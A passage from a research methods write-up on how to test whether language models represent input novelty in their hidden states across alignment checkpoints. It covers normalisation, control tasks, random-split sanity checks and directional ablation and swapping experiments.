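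The length of the hidden states also matters. Dividing each one by its length cut FPR95 from 33.5% to 27.8% in one version of CLIP but raised it from 35.7% to 38.7% in a vision transformer. Janiak and colleagues could predict much of the variation between models from how many directions the ordinary images vary in locally and how quickly the variance falls from the largest direction to the smallest. Measuring both at each OLMo checkpoint would help explain a change in AUROC and show whether the pattern holds for text, since their study covers only image models.

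If several reasonable versions of the detector all get worse by a similar amount, the loss is probably not specific to one formula.

### Control tasks

A probe trained on labelled examples can learn to separate novel inputs from familiar ones even if the model doesn't represent anything like novelty. Control tasks test for this by training the same probe on an arbitrary distinction. For example, a researcher could randomly assign each possible opening word to group A or group B, then train the probe to predict the group from the hidden state. If the probe scored 0.97 on novelty and 0.95 on the arbitrary groups, its novelty score would be weak evidence that the model represents novelty. A simpler probe that scored 0.93 on novelty and 0.60 on the groups would be better evidence.

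Other controls show whether a change is specific to novelty. Tsatsos measured 38 further directions, built from labels unrelated to safety. In the models trained on another model's reasoning, these rotated about as much as the safety direction, so the effect of that training was not specific to safety. Similarly, if the OLMo probes for novelty, length and language all got worse by similar amounts, alignment would have changed the hidden states in general, and there would be no reason to say it targeted the novelty signal.

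The researcher should also split the ordinary texts into two random halves and label one half unusual. A detector should then score about 0.5 at every checkpoint. A higher score would point to a mistake, such as overlap between the reference set and the test.

### Checking that the model uses the signal

Even a selective probe may find a direction that plays no part in the model's answer. To test this, a researcher can change the hidden state along that direction and see whether the answer changes. Let $u$ be the direction from ordinary to unusual texts, scaled to length 1. If $h$ is the hidden state of an unusual text and $h_0$ that of an ordinary one, then

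$$h' = h + (u^\top h_0 - u^\top h)\,u$$

gives the unusual text an ordinary value along $u$ and leaves everything else alone. If the model now calls the text ordinary more often, and equally large changes along random directions have no such effect, the model's answer depends on $u$.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used a similar swap on injected concepts. For concepts that Gemma3-27B usually detected, replacing the value along one direction with that of a poorly detected concept cut the detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping that value and replacing the rest of the vector cut it to 44.4%, so detection depended on both. Even if a swap along $u$ had no effect, the model might still be using the same information from other directions.

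Swapping hidden states between checkpoints could also show where a change occurred. Laubrock did this with the base and SFT versions of two models that have public checkpoints for each stage, as they judged who had written a text. From the middle layers onward, copying the states at the tokens after the text transferred the change in answers, while copying the states of the text itself did not. For novelty, the same result would mean alignment had changed how the model uses its representation of a text to answer, rather than the representation itself.

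An aligned model might also use the signal in replies that don't describe the text as unusual. Such a reply could include a question or a warning, or give a more cautious answer. The researcher should therefore measure these responses as well as the answer to the direct question.
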